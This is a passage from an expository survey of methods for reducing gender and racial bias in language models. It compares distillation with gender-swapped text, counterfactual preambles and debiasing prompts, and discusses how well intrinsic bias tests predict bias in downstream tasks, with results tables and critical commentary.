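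The program uses word embeddings to score each word in the continuation from −1 to 1 by how closely it points in the direction from "he" to "she". The text counts as female if its most strongly gendered word scores 0.25 or more, male if that word scores −0.25 or less, and neutral otherwise.

Most texts are neutral. Dhamala and colleagues found that only 6.57% of the profession texts in their study, which came from several models and from Wikipedia, were male or female. GPT-2's continuations of 4,153 prompts about science and technology included 146 male texts and 19 female ones. In healthcare and medicine, female texts outnumbered male ones by 68 to 43 across 1,173 prompts.

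Gupta and colleagues turn such counts into an equitability ratio. If a group of professions has $m$ male and $f$ female texts, the ratio is

$$\min\left(\frac{m}{f}, \frac{f}{m}\right)$$

It is 1 if the two genders are equally common and approaches 0 as one gender's share falls to 0. With the counts above, GPT-2 would get 0.13 for science and technology and 0.63 for healthcare and medicine. Gupta and colleagues report the average and the lowest value over the 18 groups.

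Unlike the "She works as a" example, which starts with a gender and looks at professions, this test starts with a profession and counts genders. The difference matters because blending does not correct the first gendered word after a profession.

### What happened to the generated text

The table gives the results for the distilled model, with GPT-2 small for comparison. Perplexity is measured on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and lower is better.

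| Model | Blending | Swapped text added | Perplexity | Average ratio | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | None | No | 25.17 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Distilled, no debiasing | None | No | 40.88 | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Distilled | mean | No | 40.91 | 0.499 | 0.242 |
| Distilled | max | No | 41.11 | 0.565 | 0.313 |
| Distilled | expMean | No | 41.11 | 0.576 | 0.321 |
| Distilled | swap | No | 41.22 | 0.587 | 0.303 |
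| Distilled | None | Yes | 40.93 | 0.748 | 0.497 |
| Distilled | expMean | Yes | 41.73 | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Distilled | max | Yes | 41.73 | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| Distilled, then fine-tuned | None | Yes | 41.63 | 0.869 | 0.632 |

Without debiasing, the less common gender appeared roughly half as often as the other in an average group of professions. With max blending and swapped text, it appeared about 90% as often. Perplexity rose by only 2%, from 40.88 to 41.73.

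Swapped text alone raised the ratio by 0.256 with almost no increase in perplexity, while max blending alone raised it by 0.073. Together they raised it by 0.409, more than the sum of the separate gains. This fits the structure of the loss, because one term works against the other as long as either the text or the teacher model's predictions remain stereotyped.

The mean blending rule hardly helped. The other three did similarly well without swapped text, and swap's small lead over expMean is within the variation between evaluation runs.

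A simpler alternative is to distil the model normally and then fine-tune it on original and swapped text without a teacher model. This reached a ratio of 0.869, not far below 0.901. Gupta and colleagues also started the fine-tuning from a stronger model, Hugging Face's distilled model, which had learned from the whole of OpenWebText and had a perplexity of 39.25. Fine-tuning raised perplexity by 2.4 points, compared with less than one point for the combined method. The combined method therefore seems to do less damage to the model's language, but its lead in fairness is modest. The error margins reflect five rounds of evaluation, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

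### When blending alone made GPT-2 small worse

The same procedure works when the student is as large as the teacher. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2 small for both and started the student from the teacher's weights. In this setup, distillation is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the student close to the original model.

| GPT-2 small | Perplexity | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.17 | 0.561 |
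| max blending only | 26.97 | 0.489 |
| Swapped text only | 26.60 | 0.821 |
| max blending and swapped text | 27.61 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on swapped text | 28.56 | 0.899 |

With max blending alone, the model became less fair and worse at predicting text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy term dominated, so the student mainly learned from the stereotypes in the original text. That may be right, but they do not report the control needed to settle it, a GPT-2 small trained further on the same text without blending. Blending helped a little if that extra training alone would have lowered the ratio to 0.45, say, but did harm if the ratio would have stayed at 0.561.

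On this larger student, ordinary fine-tuning was also slightly fairer than the combined method, though the difference was within the error margins. The combined method's only remaining advantage was its perplexity, which was about one point better.

Four volunteers rated the quality of the models' text from 1 to 6, giving the original GPT-2 small an average of 3.01 and the less biased version 2.71. Gupta and colleagues describe the quality as similar, and the scores overlap a great deal, but the original did better on average in both the ratings and a separate ranking. A score of 3 meant that a human probably did not write the text, so neither model was good by present standards.

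The volunteers also rated an older method, which tries to make the output fairer by putting a string of words, chosen by an automatic search, before the prompt. For the distilled model, the string was "genomes genomes Parables Nutrition Nutrition Mathematics". GPT-2 small reached a ratio of 0.839 with such a string, but the text was poor and sometimes continued the added words instead of the prompt. The method's average rank was 1.12, where 1 was worst and 3 best.

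### What an even ratio can hide

An equitability ratio of 1 means that a model writes about women and men equally often, but the ratio doesn't measure how the model describes them. A model could mention as many female as male engineers and still describe all the women as assistants. The ratio also ignores neutral texts, which are the great majority, and it is the same for a model that mentions women in half of its texts and one that mentions them in one text out of a hundred, as long as each mentions men equally often.

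Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023), in *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, pursue a somewhat different goal. Without swapping words, they train GPT-2 so that the gender of a sentence reveals as little as possible about the rest of its content. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. If 70% of a model's gendered sentences were about men, whatever the profession, the mutual information between gender and profession would be zero, but the equitability ratio would be only $30/70 \approx 0.43$. Which standard is better depends on whether one objects mainly to stereotypes about particular jobs or also to women appearing less often overall.

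### Embedding tests and biographies

Gupta and colleagues expected that a model with less bias in its text might also have less bias elsewhere. They tested this by measuring bias in the model's internal representations and on a practical task.

For the representations they used the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). It compares two sets of target words $X$ and $Y$, such as mathematics words and arts words, with two sets of attribute words $A$ and $B$, such as male and female words. For each target word $w$ it computes

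$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

where the cosine measures the similarity of two representations. A positive $s(w)$ means that $w$ is closer to the male words. The effect size is the difference between the two sets of targets in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

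A value of 0 means no bias, 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Since a language model represents the same word differently in each sentence, the test uses many samples of sentences from Reddit and combines the results.

The practical task was predicting occupations in Bias in Bios. Gupta and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on its representations. They averaged the gap in true positive rates over all occupations.

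| Model | Names and career or family | Gender and maths or arts | Gender and science or arts | Accuracy on biographies | Gender gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.326 | −0.139 | −0.040 | 0.818 | 0.1060 |
| Hugging Face's distilled model | 0.584 | 0.114 | −0.078 | 0.813 | 0.0982 |
| Distilled, no debiasing | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 | 0.815 | 0.1003 |
| Distilled, max blending | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 | 0.817 | 0.0981 |
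| Distilled, swapped text | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 | 0.816 | 0.1041 |
| Distilled, both | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 | 0.817 | 0.1020 |

Of the distilled models that Gupta and colleagues trained, the one with the most even text did worst on all three embedding tests. For example, its effect size for names was 0.532, compared with 0.314 without debiasing. Ordinary differences in training can evidently produce changes of this size, since Hugging Face's distilled model, which also has no debiasing, scored 0.584 on the same test. The increase therefore does not prove that the method makes representations more biased, but there is no sign of a consistent improvement. Among the versions of GPT-2 small, the one with swapped text alone had the highest value of all, 0.752 for science and arts.

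Gupta and colleagues relate this to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), which found little connection between bias in embedding tests and bias in practical tasks. However, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) later found a closer connection on a coreference test when both measures covered the same bias.

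On the biographies, the gap stayed at about 0.10 whatever Gupta and colleagues did to the language model, including retraining it on swapped text. They then deleted gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier, a simpler method that De-Arteaga and colleagues had used. With Hugging Face's distilled model, this lowered the gap by about a third, to 0.0658, with an accuracy of 0.815.

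The rest of the gap remained because biographies reveal gender in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a person's gender after such deletions, on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, partly from words like "husband" and "women".

Fairer text may not have helped here because the method makes the model's next-word probabilities more even without removing gender from its representations. The model still needs to represent gender to continue a sentence about "she" with "her", for example. The new classifier can read gender from those representations and learn from the biographies that surgeons are usually men. Gupta and colleagues had also dropped the part of distillation that acts directly on the representations. They did not test this explanation.

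### Errors in the swapped text

The program found gendered words to swap in about 78% of the training sequences. Gupta and colleagues checked 500 swapped sentences by hand and judged 22 (4.4%) to be wrong. Most of the errors were mismatches between names and pronouns. For example, a swapped sentence about Onelki Garcia, a male baseball pitcher, contained "she only allowed 1 hit".

The word list also contains some doubtful pairs, such as "feminism" and "masculism" or "lesbians" and "gays", which change much more than a person's gender. The swapped text still made the output far more even, so the method tolerates some noise. The experiment doesn't show how much cleaner swaps would improve the results.

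### Weaker results for race

Gupta and colleagues also tried the method on race, with four groups common in the United States: African, Asian, European and Hispanic Americans. Unlike "father", which pairs with "mother", a surname like Vazquez has no obvious counterpart, so the program replaced names and other words at random with words from another group. For instance, it turned "Vazquez and Maritza" into "Banks and Maritza".

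To measure bias, they had the models continue BOLD's prompts about people of each group. A classifier then labeled each text as a positive or negative portrayal of the person. Each group's score is the number of positive texts divided by the number of negative ones, and a fair model should have the same score for all four groups.

| Distilled model | African American | Asian American | European American | Hispanic and Latino | Spread |
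|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.219 | 1.653 | 1.364 | 1.049 | 0.258 |
| max blending and swapped text | 1.056 | 1.404 | 1.145 | 0.870 | 0.222 |

The spread between the groups narrowed from 0.258 to 0.222, which Gupta and colleagues call promising but not substantial. Even that may be too generous, because the model portrayed all four groups less favourably, and a spread naturally shrinks when all the scores do. The groups were no closer in relative terms, since the highest score was 1.58 times the lowest before debiasing and 1.61 times afterwards.

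Gupta and colleagues give several possible reasons. Replacing first names and surnames independently creates unlikely combinations, and names are a poor guide to race. Their name lists also assume an American setting, while much of the training text is about people elsewhere, so it makes little sense when a swap turns an Indian person in India into an "African American" one.

### Limits of the method

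The experiments cover only English and two genders. Gupta and colleagues left out non-binary people because language models of the time often represented them too poorly for a meaningful analysis. They also warn that someone could misuse the same tools, for example by removing every mention of a group from the training text. They conclude from the mixed results that researchers should assess fairness separately for each task, and that it makes little sense to call a model fair in general.

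Blending also requires the teacher model's probabilities for every token in two versions of the text, which a developer who can only get finished answers from a commercial model does not have. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that someone who downloads a finished student often lacks the original training text as well. They adjust finished students with pairs of good and bad answers, while limiting how much the model's other predictions change. In distilled versions of GPT-2, this improved a measure of ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and usually changed perplexity by less than 1%. They tested truthfulness and ethics but not gender bias. To reduce gender bias, a developer with only the finished student can still fine-tune it on swapped text, which gave nearly the same equitability ratio as the full method in Gupta and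 colleagues' experiments.

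## Placing anti-stereotypical sentences before the prompt

A counterfactual preamble is an anti-stereotypical sentence, such as "Austin became a dental hygienist", that a user places before a prompt to reduce gender bias. Oba, Kaneko and Bollegala (2023, revised 2024) tested such preambles in *In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models*. They intended the method for closed models such as GPT-4 but ran their experiments on three open ones.

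### Four kinds of preamble

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual, simple | Austin became a dental hygienist. |
| Counterfactual, detailed | Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist. |
| Descriptive, simple | Dental hygienists ensure oral health. |
| Descriptive, detailed | Dental hygienists focus on promoting oral health and hygiene. |

A counterfactual preamble gives a person of one gender a job held mostly by people of the other gender. Oba and colleagues used US labour statistics to choose jobs in which at least 70% of workers are women or at least 70% are men. The names are the 30 most popular for girls and for boys born in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. A program combines names and jobs at random. The detailed version of the preamble states the person's gender because a weak model may not infer it from the name. It also presents Austin as an exception, which contradicts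 the stereotype for him but confirms it for men in general.

A descriptive preamble explains what people in a job do without mentioning gender, in the hope that the model will then treat the job as gender-neutral. Oba and colleagues wrote these preambles by hand. The simple version adds three words to the name of the job, and the detailed version adds seven.

### Choosing sentences by perplexity

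Oba and colleagues generated 200 preambles of each kind and computed each one's perplexity with the model they wanted to debias. They kept the few with the lowest perplexity and joined them, starting with the lowest. Trying every combination would have taken too much computation, and long preambles can make even the anti-stereotypical sentences in a test less likely.

Some evidence suggests that models perform better with prompts that are more predictable to them. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) compared about a hundred prompts asking a 175-billion-parameter model for the topic of a news article. Perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, so the more predictable prompts were usually more accurate. For classifying film reviews, the correlation was 0.14, so perplexity was no help in choosing a prompt. Oba and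 colleagues found that preambles made of randomly chosen sentences needed more sentences to reach their lowest bias score than preambles made of ranked ones.

For all three models, the three top-ranked detailed counterfactual preambles were about women, and seven of those nine preambles described a woman who became a "plumber, pipefitter, and steamfitter". This official job title probably ranks high because a model can easily predict the rest of it after "plumber, pipefitter", which lowers the sentence's average perplexity. The ranking therefore partly favors long stock phrases, and a user who keeps only three sentences may end up with none about men. Ranking also requires the model's word probabilities, which a user of a closed model may not have.

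### The Relative Bias Score

The usual CrowS-Pairs score counts only the pairs in which the stereotyped sentence $s$ is more likely than the anti-stereotyped sentence $a$, and Oba and colleagues wanted a finer measure. Suppose a model gives $s$ a probability of 0.63 and $a$ 0.21, and a preamble changes these to 0.48 and 0.41. The probabilities are now almost equal, but $s$ is still more likely, so the count stays the same.

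Their Relative Bias Score instead averages the logarithm of the ratio over all pairs in the dataset $D$:

$$\text{RBS} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \log\frac{P(s \mid c)}{P(a \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the preamble, or empty if there is none. The probabilities cover only the words of $s$ and $a$, not the preamble. In the example, the preamble lowers the score from $\log(0.63/0.21) \approx 1.10$ to $\log(0.48/0.41) \approx 0.16$. The stereotyped sentence goes from being three times as likely as the other one to only 1.17 times as likely.

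However, positive and negative scores can cancel out. A model that scores 1.10 on one pair and −1.10 on another would average zero despite a strong preference in both cases. Oba and colleagues also treat the lowest score as the best, but a score below zero would mean that the model now prefers the anti-stereotyped sentences.

### Results on CrowS-Pairs

Oba and colleagues tested three models, MPT-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B, on the 262 gender items of CrowS-Pairs and plotted the scores. Each model has about 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained.

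All four kinds of preamble lowered the Relative Bias Score in all three models, and the simple count showed similar trends. Counterfactual preambles lowered it more than descriptive ones, and the detailed wording gave the best result for MPT and LLaMA2. Each kind of preamble worked best with three sentences or fewer. Oba and colleagues found the best number of sentences using the test items themselves, so a user who fixed the number in advance should expect a somewhat smaller effect.

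The preambles also did better than two existing prompts. One was a plain instruction to avoid bias and gender stereotyping. Oba and colleagues suspect that it failed because models of this size are poor at following instructions and at handling the word "not". The other combined a longer instruction to treat all groups equally with eight worked examples from BBQ, four that fit a stereotype and four that go against one. A biased model may learn little from the four stereotypical examples, since it might have produced them itself.

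LLaMA2, the strongest of the three models on general benchmarks, ended up with the lowest bias. Oba and colleagues conclude that more capable models make better use of preambles. That is possible, but LLaMA2 also started out less biased than MPT, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

### The cost in accuracy

Oba and colleagues tested whether the preambles harm other abilities, using 100 questions each from COPA and HellaSwag. A COPA question might state that a man ran up a hill and ask whether his heart then beats softly or noisily. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings to a short scene. The option most predictable to the model counts as its answer.

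Accuracy fell by between 0 and 7 percentage points. The detailed counterfactual preambles lowered it least, by at most 4 points, and some preambles raised it. Each test had 100 questions, so one point is one question, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The results rule out a collapse in accuracy, but a consistent loss of two or three points would be hard to detect.

### Surprise, or a push in the other direction?

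Oba and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that counterfactual sentences work better than neutral ones because they are more surprising to a biased model. This explanation seems to conflict with their ranking, which picks the least surprising sentences of each kind. Both can hold if the wording is familiar and only the combination of the person's gender and job is unexpected. One could test the explanation by comparing preambles that share their wording but differ in how unusual the job is for the person's gender.

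Another explanation is that the sentences push the model towards the opposite stereotype. One of Oba and colleagues' examples suggests this. LLaMA2 compared a sentence about a man who is highly skilled in computer-aided engineering with the same sentence about a woman. Adding the preamble "Despite being a female, Alyssa became a firefighter" lowered the score for this pair by 375.9%. Since a fall of 100% would have removed the preference, this means the preference reversed and became more than two and a half times as strong as before.

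In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow users' requests. They used WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test. The models had to choose which of two workers the pronoun referred to, or answer "unknown". The bias for each occupation is how often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male minus how often when it is female. They averaged the absolute values over 40 occupations, so opposite biases cannot cancel out.

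Each question follows a blunt claim, such as that all (or most) flutists are men and all (or most) drummers are women. The table gives the correlation between a model's occupation biases with these prompts and its biases when it only continues the sentence. A negative value means that the biases have largely changed direction.

| Model | Claim before the question | Bias (ideal 0) | Correlation | Accuracy, stereotypical sentences | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical sentences |
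|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 27.8 | 0.98 | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | "All" | 18.1 | −0.62 | 80.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | "Most" | 9.3 | −0.47 | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 9.9 | 0.94 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | "All" | 29.0 | −0.80 | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | "Most" | 18.1 | −0.74 | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| Falcon 40B | None | 28.2 | 0.97 | 98.3% | 87.3% |
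| Falcon 40B | "All" | 15.5 | 0.87 | 86.4% | 81.2% |
| Falcon 40B | "Most" | 12.3 | 0.58 | 93.8% | 91.4% |

These figures fit very well with the idea that the added sentences push a model away from its stereotypes. The larger Llama model had little bias to begin with, and the claim about "all" workers made it almost three times as biased, in the opposite direction. The smaller one had more bias to offset, so it became less biased, especially with the milder "most". Falcon kept its original stereotypes, but they were weaker. The same sentence can therefore be too strong for one model and too weak for another, and a user would need to measure a model's bias first to know which.

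Extra text alone did not have this effect. When Sivakumar and colleagues used irrelevant claims, such as that all people are alive, the smaller Llama's bias was 28.9, about the same as with no added claims. Oba and colleagues had no such control, which matters most for their descriptive preambles, since these don't mention gender. A single sentence about what dental hygienists do lowered LLaMA2's score on the engineering pair by 109%, which also reversed it, and neither surprise nor an opposite stereotype explains that well.

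It could also be that any mention of gender changes the output. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six instruction-tuned models about people with physical attributes such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test, the models shifted from "he" towards "they", with "she" in between. Gao and Kreiss warn against mistaking such compliance for a real reduction in bias.

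Whether examples reduce bias depends on their content, not just on whether they mention gender. Sivakumar and colleagues put 100 worked examples before each question they gave the smaller Llama model. Its bias was 27.8 without examples, 30.6 with stereotypical examples, 20.6 with anti-stereotypical ones and 18.3 with a balanced mix. The balanced mix did at least as well as the anti-stereotypical examples, which doesn't support the idea that examples must be surprising to reduce bias. The mix also included questions whose correct answer was "unknown", which may have taught the model to guess less.

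### Debiasing instructions from general to specific

A user can also tell the model in general terms that women and men do all kinds of work, without inventing a person. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, tried six instructions that varied in detail. Their benchmark, OccuGender, covers 20 jobs that mostly women do and 20 that mostly men do, according to US labour statistics. The paper's current version tests five base models, which have only been pretrained, and the instruction-tuned version of each.

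OccuGender has 50 prompt templates, and every job appears in every template, so that the wording cannot favour one group of jobs. Half of them ask directly for the gender of, say, a plumber. The other half have the model continue a text such as "I recently met a plumber", where the next word is likely to be a pronoun. If $P_m$, $P_f$ and $P_d$ are the probabilities of male, female and other words (including "they"), the share for gender $g$ is

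$$\tilde{P}_g = \frac{P_g}{P_m + P_f + P_d}$$

Without debiasing, instruction tuning often strengthened stereotypes about women's jobs. In the pronoun test, for example, the female share for these jobs was 55.3% in Llama-3-8B and 86.2% in its tuned version.

Chen and colleagues used ten of the templates for the debiasing experiment. The table shows the pronoun test results for three of the instructions. The general one is "Imagine a world with no bias regarding gender." The one closest to a counterfactual preamble says that many women and non-binary people work in jobs associated with men, and many men and non-binary people work in jobs associated with women. The most explicit one is a request to use pronouns of all genders with equal likelihood.

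| Model | Instruction | Men's jobs: male / female / other (%) | Women's jobs: male / female / other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82 / 12 / 6 | 37 / 58 / 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | General | 70 / 23 / 8 | 33 / 60 / 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reminder about jobs | 62 / 25 / 13 | 36 / 52 / 13 |
| Llama-3-8B | Equal pronouns | 54 / 27 / 20 | 37 / 45 / 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | None | 73 / 19 / 8 | 9 / 87 / 4 |
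| Llama-3-8B, tuned | General | 38 / 37 / 25 | 11 / 75 / 13 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | Reminder about jobs | 30 / 49 / 21 | 12 / 73 / 15 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | Equal pronouns | 12 / 26 / 62 | 10 / 41 / 49 |

The tuned model reacts much more strongly, and more specific instructions generally have a larger effect. But the reminder about jobs reduced the male share for men's jobs from 73% to 30%, while raising it for women's jobs only from 9% to 12%. As a result, the model favours women in both groups. The tuned version of Mistral-7B even became less likely to write about men in women's jobs, with their share falling from 8.2% to 4.0%. This looks more like the shift away from "he" that Gao and Kreiss found than a push towards the opposite stereotype.

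Asking for equal pronouns did not produce them either. The tuned Gemma-2-9B put 97.3% of the probability for men's jobs on "they" and other neutral words. Whether that is a success depends on the purpose. A neutral pronoun avoids guessing a person's gender, but it doesn't help a novelist who wants more female plumbers in a story. Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open what an unbiased model should do.

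Results were less predictable when the prompt asked for the gender directly. The reminder about jobs raised the tuned Gemma-2-9B's male share for men's jobs from 89.7% to 97.1%. The general instruction raised the tuned Gemma-7B's male share for women's jobs from 20.5% to 83.5%, which reverses the stereotype. There were only five templates of each type, so a few unusual responses to the wording can change these figures a lot.

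### Counterfactual preambles on instruction-tuned models

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the best check on Oba and colleagues' method. Their paper, *DR.GAP*, compares counterfactual preambles with a competing method they developed, which puts a worked example with gender-neutral reasoning before the prompt. The table gives scores without and with the preambles for four tuned models. Winogender is a pronoun test like WinoBias, and UnQover, like BBQ, tests question answering. Lower scores are better on these four tests, while higher scores are better on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

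| Model | WinoBias | Winogender | BBQ, ambiguous | UnQover | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 44.8 → 59.2 | 30.8 → 42.8 | 1.27 → 0.70 | 0.104 → 0.338 | 65.1 → 63.8 |
| Llama2-Alpaca-7B | 7.8 → 7.2 | 5.8 → 14.1 | 1.58 → 1.07 | 0.094 → 0.113 | 32.9 → 37.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.8 → 32.9 | 20.0 → 22.3 | 0.42 → 0.29 | 0.125 → 0.142 | 73.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 → 34.8 | 23.2 → 25.2 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.085 → 0.082 | 80.0 → 78.6 |

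The preambles raised the bias score on Winogender in all four models and on WinoBias in two. The two largest models' scores changed little on most tests. General knowledge scores fell by 1.3 or 1.4 points in three models and rose in the weakest one.

In two of the errors that Qiu and colleagues describe, the model followed the pattern of the preamble instead of the meaning of the sentence. The preambles were about Susan, who became a mechanical engineer, and Noah, who became a preschool and kindergarten teacher. In a sentence where an engineer tells a client that she will need to make payments on time, the model linked "she" to the engineer, although the client is the one paying. In another, where a CEO calls a teacher about his son's performance, it linked "his" to the teacher instead of the CEO.

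Qiu and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have looked for the best preambles for each model. Still, the good results on untuned 7B models clearly do not carry over reliably to other models. The newest models tested date from 2025, so it is unknown how the strongest current models would respond.

### Stereotypes that have nothing to do with jobs

Oba and colleagues based all their preambles on jobs because job statistics are easy to get, and hoped that the effect would extend to other stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs contains both job stereotypes and others, but they report only the combined score. One of the three pairs they examined individually was about a woman who had always dreamed of being a mother and a man who had always dreamed of being a father. The preamble about Alyssa the firefighter lowered the bias score for this pair too. A description of dental hygienists lowered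 it by 44%, but adding a second description, of pharmacy technicians, shrank the reduction to 4%. Results this unstable from a single pair are weak evidence that the effect extends beyond jobs.

On BBQ's gender questions, which also go beyond jobs, the bias scores of all four models in Qiu and colleagues' test fell. But the scores were already close to zero, and a BBQ score can also fall because a model answers "unknown" too often. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried other debiasing prompts on BBQ's full range of social groups. One prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on ambiguous questions from 3.00 to 0.15. But on questions where the text gives the answer, the model now replied "unknown" 77% of the time, and its accuracy dropped from 77% to 17%.

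## Whether debiasing carries over to downstream tasks

Developers usually adapt a debiased language model to a task, such as sorting job applications. The resulting system may still treat women and men differently, even if the model did well on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs. The way developers adapt the model may affect how much of the improvement remains.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. In in-context learning, the developer puts instructions or worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Let $\theta$ be the weights after debiasing, $x$ an input and $y$ an answer. The two kinds of system then make their predictions from

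$$P_{\theta + \Delta}(y \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\theta}(y \mid c, x)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that task training makes to the weights and $c$ is the added prompt. An association test measures bias in the model with weights $\theta$. Only the second system still has those weights.

In *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) expected association tests to predict downstream bias better with in-context learning. They used eight small LaMini models, with 61 to 256 million parameters, that had been trained on a larger model's output to follow instructions.

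They first measured each model's bias with CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and MBE, a test that compares the probabilities of sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". They then adapted the models to three tasks and measured bias again, using BBQ for question answering, WinoBias for coreference and BNLI for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They adapted the models either by fine-tuning them on large ordinary datasets, such as English exam questions from Chinese schools, or by in-context learning, with 16 examples from the same datasets in the prompt.

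The table gives the correlations across the eight models, with fine-tuning first and in-context learning second.

| Association test | BBQ | BNLI | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.34 |
| StereoSet | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| MBE | 0.10 / 0.29 | −0.02 / 0.35 | 0.12 / 0.31 |

The correlation is higher with in-context learning in all nine cases, averaging 0.37 against 0.16. But 0.37 is still low, as the association test then accounts for only about 14% of the variation in downstream bias. With only eight models, even the highest value, 0.44, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and the nine comparisons all reuse the same models. The experiment suggests a difference between the two settings but does not establish its size.

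### The cost of debiasing in each setting

Kaneko and colleagues also compared four debiasing methods, two of which change the model's weights. CDA trains the model on gender-swapped sentences. ALT adjusts the model's internal representations, without gender swaps, so that words such as occupations no longer point toward either gender.

The other two methods change the prompt. One adds an instruction to answer without bias or stereotypes, and the other adds counterfactual preambles like those Oba and colleagues developed. These preambles reverse the usual pairing of gender and job, but they don't contain swapped copies of the user's text.

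A method that hardly reduces bias may also hardly reduce task accuracy, so a fair comparison needs methods that reduce bias equally. Kaneko and colleagues therefore chose versions of the CDA and ALT models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the score with the instruction, then repeated the comparison for the preambles. At equal bias, CDA and ALT, which both change the model's weights, lost more task accuracy than the prompts did. This is consistent with the modest losses of 0 to 7 points that Oba and colleagues measured on COPA and HellaSwag.

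The cosine similarity between a model's final internal states for the same input, before and after debiasing, shows how far each method moved the model. A similarity of 1 would mean no change in direction. It was 0.58 to 0.66 with CDA and 0.51 to 0.60 with ALT, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 with preambles and 0.81 to 0.87 with the instruction. Prompts therefore changed the final state less, though a similarity of 0.73 is still a considerable change for a method that leaves the weights unchanged.

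Kaneko and colleagues do not report how much each method reduced bias on BBQ, BNLI or WinoBias. Their correlations show whether models with less biased associations also tend to be less biased on a task. A developer needs to know whether debiasing a given model makes it fairer on the task, which these correlations do not establish.

### How task training can undo or hide debiasing

Fine-tuning trains a model to match the labels in the task data, and nothing in that objective preserves earlier debiasing. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the Bias in Bios test data. If a training set had the same share, and equal numbers of women and men overall, a man in it would be about 5.8 times as likely as a woman to be a surgeon. A classifier can improve its accuracy on unclear biographies by learning this association, even if the language model did not have it before fine-tuning.

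Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, observed that masked language models debiased by various methods became biased again when fine-tuned on tasks, and that the bias came from both the texts and their labels. One remedy is to swap genders in the task data too, as Zhao and colleagues did for coreference.

Task training can also expose bias that the first test missed. Gupta and colleagues kept the debiased weights fixed, yet the gender gap on Bias in Bios did not shrink, perhaps because the new classifier could still infer gender from the model's representations.

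Different debiasing methods can also become hard to tell apart after fine-tuning. Parihar and colleagues debiased BERT and GPT-2 with either Context-CDA or plain CDA, fine-tuned them on three tasks, and compared the bias that remained. Context-CDA did better in only one of the six comparisons, BERT on sentence similarity, and about equally well in the rest. However, its lead on StereoSet before fine-tuning was only about a point, so the two methods differed little to begin with.

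Debiasing with a prompt avoids relearning because it involves no training. But it leaves the original stereotypes in the weights, where they can affect any answer that the prompt fails to correct.

### Do association tests predict bias in applications?

The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used WEAT, the test on which CEAT builds, to measure associations in embeddings. They then used the embeddings in systems for coreference and hate speech detection, and measured how much precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects.

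To get embeddings with many different levels of bias, the researchers increased bias in some and reduced it in others. One method removed up to 5% of the training text, either stereotypical sentences or anti-stereotypical ones. The other adjusted the embeddings after training, for instance by moving "she" closer to "housekeeper" or further from it.

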